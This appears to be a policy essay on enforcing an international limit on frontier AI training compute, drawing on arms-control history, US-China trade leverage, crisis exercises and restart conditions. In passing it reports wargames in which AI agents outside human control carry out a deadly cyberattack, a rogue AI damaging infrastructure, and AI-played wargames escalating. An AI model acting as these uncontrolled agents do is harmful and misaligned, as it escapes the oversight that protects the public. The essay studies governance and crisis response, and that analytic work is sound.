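The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside a country could help guide a missile defence, which the treaty restricted. In July 1983, an American satellite found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, that faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft.

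In January 1984, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States still signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, but in 1988 it said it would not conclude an agreement to cut long-range weapons while the radar stood. The Soviet Union had stopped construction by then. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that building it had violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

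The response to the Soviet biological weapons programme was much weaker. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors who could check that claim.

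The programme continued for another decade. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and described it. The British and American governments kept their pressure on Mikhail Gorbachev private, partly because they did not want to weaken him. Inspectors from both countries visited some of the laboratories in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US government says Russia still has an offensive programme.

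The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised concerns with Russia about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and deployed the missile. In December 2017, the United States put two Russian companies on its trade blacklist and began research on a comparable missile. It left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned just over two weeks later, but Russia kept its own missile.

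Moscow dismantled the radar but kept the missile, and its leaders' preferences explain the difference better than mutual vulnerability, which was present in both cases. Gorbachev wanted large arms cuts and better relations with the West, and the radar stood in the way. Vladimir Putin had complained since 2007 that the INF Treaty restricted Russia while other countries in the region built such missiles. In the model, R − P was large for Gorbachev and small or negative for Putin, so the threat to end the treaty gave Putin little reason to comply.

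Three violations by one country are weak evidence, and the end of the Cold War affected two of them. Even in the successful case, six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet promise to dismantle it, enough time for more than twenty 100-day training runs on the example cluster. The delay did limited harm because the radar never became operational. A half-built data centre isn't operational either, so the best time to confront a great power is before its chips start training.

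### Rare earths against chips

The most recent test of economic leverage between the United States and China concerned rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets.

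The United States retaliated with restrictions on exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts, then lifted them as China resumed shipments. The dispute resumed on 29 September, when the United States extended its export controls to companies owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its list and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. It also said it would review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case.

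The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software. Within three weeks the two governments had a deal. China suspended its October measures for a year, and in return the United States suspended its September rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but the licensing system China introduced in April remained in place.

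This leverage works within weeks and in both directions, which makes it a poor basis for enforcement. If the United States punished a forbidden Chinese training run, China could cut off magnets until American factories closed. Since the United States gave up its September rule to keep rare earths flowing, Chinese leaders might expect it to back down again, which would lower r in the deterrence inequality. The same threat would give China a strong non-military way to punish an American violation, but a magnet shortage would not switch off chips that an American company had already installed.

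Each government also uses its leverage in other disputes, so it may have less available when a violation occurs. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected after the United States restricted remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire later that month. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

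### Restarting in response

The simplest arrangement that needs no higher authority is a reciprocal restart, in which one country may resume training if the other violates the limit. Iklé's objection to restoration applies here, and resuming the kind of training that the limit is meant to stop is itself dangerous. But if the other country can catch up quickly, a credible threat to restart could prevent a violation by making a decisive lead less likely.

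Suppose a violator starts a 100-day run on 100,000 chips and its rival discovers it on day 30. If the rival has to do the same amount of computation, and training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, it finishes on these days:

| Rival's chips | Days needed to restart | Day the rival finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 14 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 144 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 220 |
| 50,000 | 14 | 244 |

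Only the rival with 200,000 chips finishes before the violator. American companies own far more chips, so the arrangement would protect the United States better than China, and China would probably ask for compensation, such as a lower cap on the size of American clusters. To restart within two weeks, each country would also need to keep a complete cluster and its staff standing by, which would shorten the time needed to cheat.

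Instead of a full restart, the injured country could limit its own forbidden training to the amount it can show the violator has done, and stop when inspectors confirm that the violator has stopped. This would make it easier to return to the agreement after an accident. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that if one state races to build superintelligence, other states that have their own chips and doubt they can stop it may abandon the agreement. A government in that position is unlikely to limit its training to the amount its rival has done.

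### Chips within the other side's reach

Rulers used to exchange hostages to guarantee treaties, and countries could host each other's chips for the same purpose. Chinese companies could keep some of their chips in data centres in the United States, and American companies could keep some in China. If either government broke the limit, the other could cut power to the chips it was hosting or seize them.

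China would find it hard to place enough chips abroad to prevent a violation. If it moved 90% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, the remaining 112,000 could still fill the example cluster, so the arrangement would work mainly as a penalty. A million chips cost about $30 billion at the price used for that cluster, and a country that lost them would start the race further behind. In the repeated game, if that loss reduced P from 4 to 1, the expected loss from cheating would rise from 54 to 81.

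The host could also seize the chips during an unrelated dispute. Trade threats have been frequent enough for both governments to take this risk seriously, and neither would want its companies' data in the other's buildings. A neutral host with authority to cut the power when inspectors certify a violation would be safer, though both governments could put pressure on it. Companies might accept this for commercial services that hold little secret data, but I expect both governments would keep their military and most advanced systems at home.

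### Controlling supply together

If the United States, China and their main suppliers joined the same agreement, they could jointly approve every large chip delivery. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks such a coalition would make it virtually impossible for any outside country to produce the most advanced AI hardware. The coalition would have less power over its own leading members, since they already have large stocks of chips and China makes some of its own.

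Small, regular deliveries would give the members more to lose by breaking the agreement. Suppose that China is due to receive 400,000 chips for permitted uses. If 50,000 arrive each quarter, breaking the agreement after the first delivery forfeits the other 350,000, whereas China would forfeit none if they had all arrived at once. China could supply rare earths on the same schedule, so each country would always have something left to withhold.

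A fixed delivery schedule becomes weaker as it nears its end, because after the last delivery there is nothing left to withhold. Deliveries would therefore have to continue for as long as the limit did, perhaps as replacements for old chips that owners hand in, which would also avoid adding to the total number of chips. The arrangement would lose force as Chinese chips improved and other countries opened rare-earth mines and refineries, so negotiators could not treat it as permanent.

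### What the two governments agreed in 2026

All these arrangements require both governments to prefer a limit on training compute to a race. Their talks in 2026 show that both want to avoid accidents, which is a much weaker commitment.

Talks between the United States and China on AI began before Trump's second term. *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (陈, 2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, traces them to a 2023 summit in San Francisco and a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

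China and the United States went a little further in Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would have to report.

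The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi called for cooperation to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump listed superintelligence among the areas for closer cooperation. Xinhua did not mention any limit on development. 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* that Trump told NBC he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal limits would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

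US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent added that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

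### Refusals to slow down

Trump has refused to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Trump then said that this could make the United States lose its lead. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports.

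China has been less direct. On 14 September, Xinhua quoted foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that spreading "threat narratives" and pursuing confrontation served nobody's interests. He did not say whether China would slow down. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti relays Bloomberg's interpretation that Beijing had rejected the call and showed no readiness to slow voluntarily. Guo gave a fuller answer the next day, also reported by Xinhua, saying that faster progress made timely measures against loss of control more important. He wanted a global framework negotiated through the United Nations and said a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone.

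China had reason to distrust this proposal because Amodei wanted the United States to slow down while extending its lead over China, partly through stricter controls on chips and remote computing. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea a "Cold War script" aimed at China. Beijing's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal limit on both countries. It might still refuse such a limit, since it sees AI as important for economic growth.

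Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lianhe Zaobao that cooperation could start with limited, verifiable risks that neither country wants. Unexplained frontier training runs might qualify. The two governments could agree that either may ask about such a run through the incident channel, and that the other must reply within a day. This would give them practice in handling accusations before a compute limit existed. China Review News quotes Guo as saying on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating through the AI dialogue.

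Either government could still stop answering if relations deteriorated. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore it until November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A compute agreement should therefore treat a missed reply as grounds for an inspection, so that a violator can't gain time by not responding.

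## Exercises that test readiness

Governments can find some enforcement problems beforehand through exercises, in which officials practise responding to an invented violation. A treaty can give a government one day to answer a question about a training run, but the official on duty may not know whom to call. An intelligence agency that has agreed to share evidence may refuse once it sees which informer is at risk. A judge may decide that officials have no authority to cut a data centre's power. Officials can also only guess how long each step will take until somebody tries it.

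### What each kind of exercise can test

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, a facilitator presents a scenario and asks officials what they would do. In a decision game, or wargame, officials usually form opposing teams and respond to events as they unfold, as The Conversation's *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (2025) explains. In drills and field exercises, participants do the work instead of describing it.

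| Exercise | What people do | What it tests best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Talk through a scenario | Gaps in plans and legal powers | How long anything takes |
| Decision game | Play rival governments or companies | How one side's response changes the other's | Whether staff can carry out the orders |
| Unannounced drill | Carry out one real step without warning | Speed, and whether people and equipment are available | Bargaining between governments |
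| Full field exercise | Take people and equipment to a site for days or weeks | Whether the steps work together in real conditions | Willingness to bear the cost of a real response |

Discussion exercises are inexpensive enough to repeat often, but they don't test how long an action takes. An official can say in five seconds that she would freeze a bank account, however long the real freeze would take.

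Unannounced drills can produce much worse results than expected. Undercover American investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked in 2015. In a similar drill for a compute limit, testers might call the duty officer late on a Sunday, ask her to have a cloud company suspend a test account, and time how long that takes.

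### Interdiction, inspection and cyber exercises

Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) have practised intercepting weapons shipments together since its first year. Australia hosted the first exercise in October 2003 in the Coral Sea (Huisken, *Proliferation Security Initiative*). A year later, the US Department of Defense (2004) brought experts from 17 countries to the Naval War College for a game that tested how they decided whether to intercept a shipment.

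Later exercises combined several methods. According to DVIDS, an American military news service, an exercise called Leading Edge began with training in boarding and searching ships, moved to a port to practise customs and police work, and ended with a discussion of what to do after a seizure. In June 2026, more than sixty officials from 13 countries met in Oslo for briefings, a port demonstration and a one-day tabletop exercise. National Defense University's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026) describes what they practised but doesn't report how long tasks took or what mistakes they made. The officials will probably cooperate more easily in a crisis after meeting, but an outsider can't tell whether they have become any faster.

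The inspectors who would enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have run a more demanding exercise. The treaty is not in force, so they can't yet carry out real inspections. In November 2014, their organisation, the CTBTO, began a five-week search beside the Dead Sea in Jordan for evidence of a nuclear test by an invented country called Maridia. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball) reports that more than 200 people took part, at an estimated cost of $10.3 million. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) adds that they used 150 tons of equipment.

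CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* quotes the head of the evaluation team's preliminary verdict that the exercise had succeeded on its own terms and improved on the previous one in 2008. But the steep terrain limited the system for detecting aftershocks from an explosion much more than smaller rehearsals in Austria and Hungary had led the team to expect. A compute inspectorate should likewise practise in a large working data centre, because a few racks in a training room will not reproduce its noise, locked cages and thousands of cables.

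The exercise in Jordan tested whether inspectors could find evidence. After a real inspection, they would report to the treaty's Executive Council, which would decide whether a violation had occurred (CTBTO, *Testing the CTBT Final Verification Measure*, 2023). The exercise could not show how governments would vote on the report or what they would do next.

National cyber exercises come closer to testing how scattered evidence reaches a decision-maker. In February 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security ran Cyber Storm, a simulated attack involving more than 100 public and private organisations. The players handled single attacks fairly well, but they treated most incidents as separate and struggled to connect them. The same could happen with a forbidden training run if the power company notices the electricity use, customs notices missing servers, and neither knows what the other has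 seen. Malaysia, which appears in several chip-smuggling cases, has also held a cyber-crisis exercise for its security sector (ISIS Malaysia, *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector*, 2026).

### Games about AI crises

RAND, an American research organisation, has run many two-hour games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it loosely defines as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

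The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if an AI agent was loose, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. These two responses would be hard to combine. In all four runs, the players also tried to shut down the affected systems and found that the United States had no detailed plan for doing so.

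Another game tested how American officials would react to a reported Chinese programme to build AGI within 12 months. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found, after six runs, that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China, while those who worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's.

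*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet whose government had funded a model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis, they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. Acting against the developer also meant admitting their own failure and harming a company they had backed. A government that had subsidised a forbidden training run would be in the same position.

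Some games deal directly with conflict over AI. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies racing to build powerful systems. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that fall behind in the game sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI programme. In seven other games, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, the players struggled to identify the attacker and agree on a response soon enough to be useful.

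At least one tabletop exercise has included an agreement to pause AI. One player reported that the human teams won easily when the American government led the pause. In another version, China wanted a pause but the United States did not, and China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it. That game tested whether countries would join an agreement, not how they would enforce one.

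OpenAI says it also runs preparedness exercises, and it and Anthropic have reportedly considered what would happen if a rogue AI damaged power or financial systems (Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). But no published exercise, including those from 2026, appears to have had officials use specified legal powers to respond to a detected breach of a compute limit while observers timed each step.

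### A model exercise for a suspected 100-day run

Such an exercise could run for seven days in real time, including a weekend. The officials who would handle a real case would work from their own offices. The organisers would tell them that inspectors have just noticed suspicious activity at a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, where a training run may have begun 30 days earlier.

| Day | Evidence released | Decision required | Time recorded | Pass mark |
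|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power readings resemble training, but the operator says it is serving users | Open a case and question the host state | From alert to the host's acknowledgement | 6 hours |
| 2 | An engineer reports an undeclared job, and one agency has an intercept that supports her | Share the evidence without exposing its sources | From receipt to delivery abroad | 12 hours |
| 3 | The operator's logs cover only 70% of the chips' time | Order a temporary pause | From logs to signed order | 12 hours |
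| 4 | The operator refuses and appeals to a court | Cut the grid supply | From refusal to loss of power | 24 hours |
| 5 | The site switches to its own generators | Stop fuel deliveries and freeze the operator's assets | From report to both taking effect | 24 hours |
| 6 | Saved files have reached rented chips in another country | Suspend the account there | From request to suspension | 4 hours |
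| 7 | Inspectors rerun part of the recorded work | Declare a violation or lift every measure | From result to correct decision | 12 hours |

The pass marks are illustrative. Orders would target harmless stand-ins, such as a rack of test chips with its own power switch, a bank account opened for the exercise, and a cloud account with no customer. Independent observers should stop the clock when the power goes off or the account closes, because an order has no effect until someone carries it out.

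Before the exercise, the organisers would draw lots to decide whether the site was guilty. The evidence would be the same in both versions until day 7. In the innocent version, the operator might refuse the pause because hospitals depend on its service, and the files sent abroad might be a routine backup. Without this version, officials could pass by shutting everything down as fast as possible.

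When the site is guilty, the players pass overall if the test chips are off by the end of day 7. At that point the imaginary run would be 37% complete, with about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP done. The players could not prevent a breach of a limit like MIRI's, but they could deny the violator most of the planned run. When the site is innocent, the players must avoid irreversible damage and let the operator resume work within 12 hours of the rerun.

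Someone other than the players has to set the pass marks beforehand. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, cites similar advice from a crisis-response software company and quotes a security researcher who warns that an exercise without clear aims becomes "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". If a restart of frontier training ever depended on passing, governments would have an even stronger reason to set easy marks. Organisers should also remove a key person without warning, as one consultant quoted by Hurley does by announcing that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift.

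### What ten successful drills prove

Suppose that a response fails with probability f each time, independently of the other times. The probability that n drills all succeed is

(1 − f)^n

To find the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were about 26%, ten drills in a row would still succeed one time in twenty.

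| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in ten drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 26% to about 39%. Testing the steps separately leaves even more doubt about the whole response. Suppose each of four steps passed all ten of its drills but worked only 74% of the time, the lowest rate compatible with that record. If failures were independent, all four steps would work together only about 30% of the time. Short drills are good for finding faults, but governments also need to practise the whole sequence.

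Real drills are weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because they are neither independent nor identical trials. Staff learn from each drill, which is useful, but they may also learn the scenario. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their game between its four runs. Rich Girven had earlier counted 52 RAND games using nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six games per scenario. Thirty successes at declared sites would also be little evidence that a search would succeed at a hidden site whose owner expected it.

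Computer opponents could make it cheaper to try more scenarios. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July tabletop exercise in which members of Congress played the U.S. government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. But a simulated rival's behavior may result from the design of the game. An analysis of AI-played wargames in War on the Rocks suggested that the models might have escalated because of the games' objectives rather than their own dispositions, but there were too few runs of each game to tell which explanation was right.

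Players also know that nobody will lose a job or retaliate when the exercise ends. The Conversation reports that participants in a RAND Europe game about regulating AI in health care typically agreed within minutes. The real decision to refer Iran to the UN Security Council took years, partly because negotiations were at stake. Drills are therefore a much better test of how fast officials carry out a decision than of whether leaders would make it.

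Governments could make the test slightly more realistic by accepting a small real cost, such as holding an actual chip delivery for a day and compensating the buyer. A minister who refuses even that is unlikely to impose sanctions that could close factories.

### Revealing plans and causing alarm

Exercises can also help a violator. If it learns that freezing assets takes nine days, it knows how long it has to move its money. *Proving the Negative*, in *War on the Rocks*, makes a related point about monitoring AI, that each added measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets. This is awkward when the United States and China practise together, because each is preparing in case the other cheats. They could rehearse inspections and emergency calls jointly, test their intelligence sharing separately, and publish whether they passed but not how long each step took.

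Keeping every exercise result secret would weaken deterrence and let governments hide failures from the people who could make them fix the problem. An independent evaluator could see the full results and publicly report any failure that happened twice.

Mistaking an exercise for an attack is more dangerous. On 9 November 1979, American fighters took off after someone mistakenly sent a recorded missile-attack scenario outside the air-defence headquarters. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Governments also have reason to suspect a rival's exercises. Russia and Belarus held announced exercises in February 2022, and days later Russian troops invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

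Compute drills should use separate accounts and signing keys that expire when the drill ends, so that a practice order can't shut down real chips. Organisers can tell other governments the dates of a drill without telling the officials they are testing. Governments should rehearse military strikes only in discussion exercises, with observers from the other side where possible. Flying bombers toward a rival's data centres would teach commanders a little about timing, but the rival might reasonably think an attack had begun.

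## Which capacities must exist before training restarts

Drills can show how quickly officials cut power to a data centre or close a cloud account. If governments have agreed to halt frontier training, they must also decide which responses have to work before they allow it to resume. In the table below, asterisks mark judgements, and the other entries are based on published cases, laws or designs. Time to effect is counted from the order to act and excludes time spent on detection and debate.

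| Response | Time to effect | Violators it reaches | Effect on a run in progress | Reversible? | Risk of escalation | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order and power cut by the host government | Hours to days | Anyone that government will act against | Stops it | Yes | Low* | Powers exist, but no law bans the run |
| Fines and prison | Months to years | Domestic companies and executives | Punishes | Fines yes, dissolution hardly | Low* | Only for other offences |
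| Suspending rented chips | Minutes | Cloud customers | Stops it | Yes | Low* | Partly |
| Refusing new chips and equipment | Years, for installed chips | Importers of chips | Barely slows it | Yes | Medium* | Yes, as export controls |
| Sanctions | A day for a freeze, years for a change of policy | Anyone with money or trade abroad | Mostly punishes | Mostly | Medium* | Yes, but none for compute |
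| Seizing smuggled chips | Hours once found, months to trace | Smugglers and their buyers | Prevents it, if early enough | Yes | Low in port, high at sea* | Yes, on a small scale |
| Operating licences | Days, with one-week licences | Owners of licensed chips | Stops it | Yes | Medium* | No |
| Cyberattack | Days to months* | Sites that attackers can enter* | Delays it | Partly* | High* | Probably, in secret* |
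| Military strike | Hours* | Weak states with few sites* | Stops it, or delays it if backups survive | No | Very high* | Yes, usually without a legal basis |
| Restarting in reply | Weeks to months* | A rival great power | None | No, once a model exists* | High* | Only with a large spare cluster* |

Today, only a military strike, a stop order or a cloud suspension can stop a training run outright. Stop orders and cloud suspensions both require the cooperation of the government where the chips are.

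### A domestic company at a declared site

Suppose inspectors need three days to notice that the example cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is training, officials need one day to order a stop, and the power company needs two days to disconnect the site. These times are illustrative, though Sichuan gave its power companies about two days to cut off Bitcoin mines. The 100-day run would then end on day 6. A stop order therefore meets the time condition if it also covers generators and fuel. If the company has copied the unfinished model to rented chips, officials also need the authority to suspend the rental account.

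By day 6 the cluster has performed about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By the thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten list, this is 21 times the ban threshold in the MIRI draft and twice the 10^25 proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but only 2% of the 10^27 in ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*. Under either of the two lower limits, even a good response comes too late to prevent a violation.

A physical barrier could give officials more time to act. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the algorithms of 2025, chips joined by slow network cables can answer users' questions but can't train a large model. The company would have to rewire thousands of servers before it could start training, and inspectors or cameras could notice the work. The smallest set of capacities that is enough to enforce a strict limit is therefore slow cables and a stop order that officials can carry out within a few days.

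### A hidden site supplied by smuggling

Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 smuggled chips, the host government wants to stop it, and police need five days to get a warrant, enter the building and disconnect the servers.

If the limit is 10^27, a police raid is enough, because the site would need eight years to reach it. Even if investigators took ten months to find the site, the time it took to make arrests in the Super Micro case, the site would have done only about a tenth of the forbidden amount. If the limit is 10^25, the site would pass it in 29 days, and investigators would have to find the site within 24. Satellites might miss a site of this size, so investigators would probably need an informer or an earlier warning from missing chips. If a chip registry reported missing chips 60 days before training began, investigators would have 84 days. Governments would then need to both hold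 the remaining shipments and raid the building.

No set of responses reliably enforces a limit of 10^24 against such a site. Interdiction would have to catch nearly every shipment, and the site would pass the limit in three days, too soon for almost any investigation to stop it.

If the host government is protecting the site, its police won't help, which leaves sabotage or a strike once someone has found the building.

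### A great power that withdraws openly

If a country withdraws openly, other governments don't have to detect a violation and can use all of the available time to decide and act, but that time may still be too short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The notice period is meant to give members time to stay ahead if an outsider starts building a large site. A departing great power already has its data centres, so if it ignored the limit during those four months, the example cluster could finish a 100-day run before the withdrawal took effect.

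No combination of existing responses meets the time condition in this case. Sanctions and supply cutoffs are too slow, and a strike on one cluster would leave China or the United States with many others. Operating licences that required a rival's signature could stop the run within about a week, but only if frontier chips already checked for them and the departing state had not yet removed the check.

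Scher and colleagues consider a more drastic way to gain time. If governments dismantled existing AI chips and their supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose this because people would lose today's AI systems. Their draft instead allows a cap on annual chip production, which would limit how fast the stock of chips grows but leave a great power with enough for a frontier run.

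### What proposals say about ending a halt

Scher and colleagues want restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest possible conditions for lifting them: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI systems with human interests; expert consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence; strong controls on misuse and proliferation; and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. They leave the details open. Because their Executive Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably keep the halt in place.

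*A Narrow Path* sets a 20-year period for governments to build the institutions for safer development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves most questions about a long moratorium for later. It expects governments to permit more activities as they understand AI better, and asks what conditions would make it safe to exempt a highly secure, monitored project.

Older treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight agreements or pairs of agreements, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave. Finke suggests that, during the first five years, a new organisation propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties couldn't agree on these conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

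The pause in the American bill from Sanders and Casar would end once a new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. That is closer to a readiness condition than most proposals come, but an agency can hire staff and publish rules without ever practising how to stop a training run. It also wouldn't need to show that anyone could stop one in another country.

The other bill, which Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would impose a moratorium on data-centre construction. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates" it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that this law would have to require government approval of AI products before release. Companies could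 keep training in existing data centres in the meantime, and a divided Congress could leave the moratorium in place indefinitely.

None of these proposals lists a successful test of enforcement among its conditions for restarting.

### Full, staged or unconditional restart

The case for full readiness before any restart is that if governments then fail to stop even one dangerous run, they may not be able to undo the failure. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion of a trained model an unsolved problem, partly because the parameters of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

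But full readiness would require a way to stop a great power, and none exists. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop. They hope adding the controls to chips already in use would take another one to two years. On those figures, full readiness is three to seven years away even if both governments want it.

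A staged restart would match each increase in the limit to what governments had shown they could enforce. At declared sites, they could calculate the largest safe cluster from

N ≤ (X − M)/(3.5 × 10^19 × R)

- N is the number of H100-equivalents at a site.
- X is the total training compute at which a model would become dangerous.
- M is the compute already used to train the best permitted model, which a violator could train further.
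- R is the number of days from the start of a forbidden run until it stops.
- 3.5 × 10^19 is the number of FLOP each chip performs in a day.

Let X be 10^26 and M be 5 × 10^25. If drills show that governments need 37 days to detect and stop a run, no site should have more than about 39,000 chips. If they cut this to seven days, the maximum rises to about 200,000. Companies that wanted larger clusters would have a reason to help inspectors work faster. Nobody knows the true value of X, so governments would need a wide safety margin. The formula also doesn't cover hidden sites.

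Others would restart training without any condition on enforcement. Finke's recommendations suggest this approach, since they assume that the parties cannot stop one another's development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke's conditions for restarting concern preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If researchers learned how to build advanced AI safely, a forbidden run would be less frightening. But a violator in a hurry might not use the safe methods, so safety research would reduce the need for enforcement but not remove it.

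A staged restart seems the most reasonable of the three options because governments can build the capacities for a first stage fairly soon. They would need laws that let officials stop a run at a declared site within days, a way to suspend access to rented chips the same day, and a registry that can detect missing chips before anyone installs them. All of these should pass unannounced drills before training restarts. The United States and China would also need inspectors at each other's large sites, and an agreement that permission for larger runs ends if either country expels them. The agreement wouldn't force either country to stop training, but if one expelled the inspectors, the other would know at once that the arrangement had failed.

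### Objections to a readiness condition

A temporary halt becomes permanent if restarting depends on a condition nobody can meet, so governments have good reason not to require the ability to defeat a great power. They can instead list capacities they know how to build, publish the pass marks and set a date for reviewing them. A review is safer than ending the halt automatically. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and a fixed end date would also give them an occasion to lobby against renewal.

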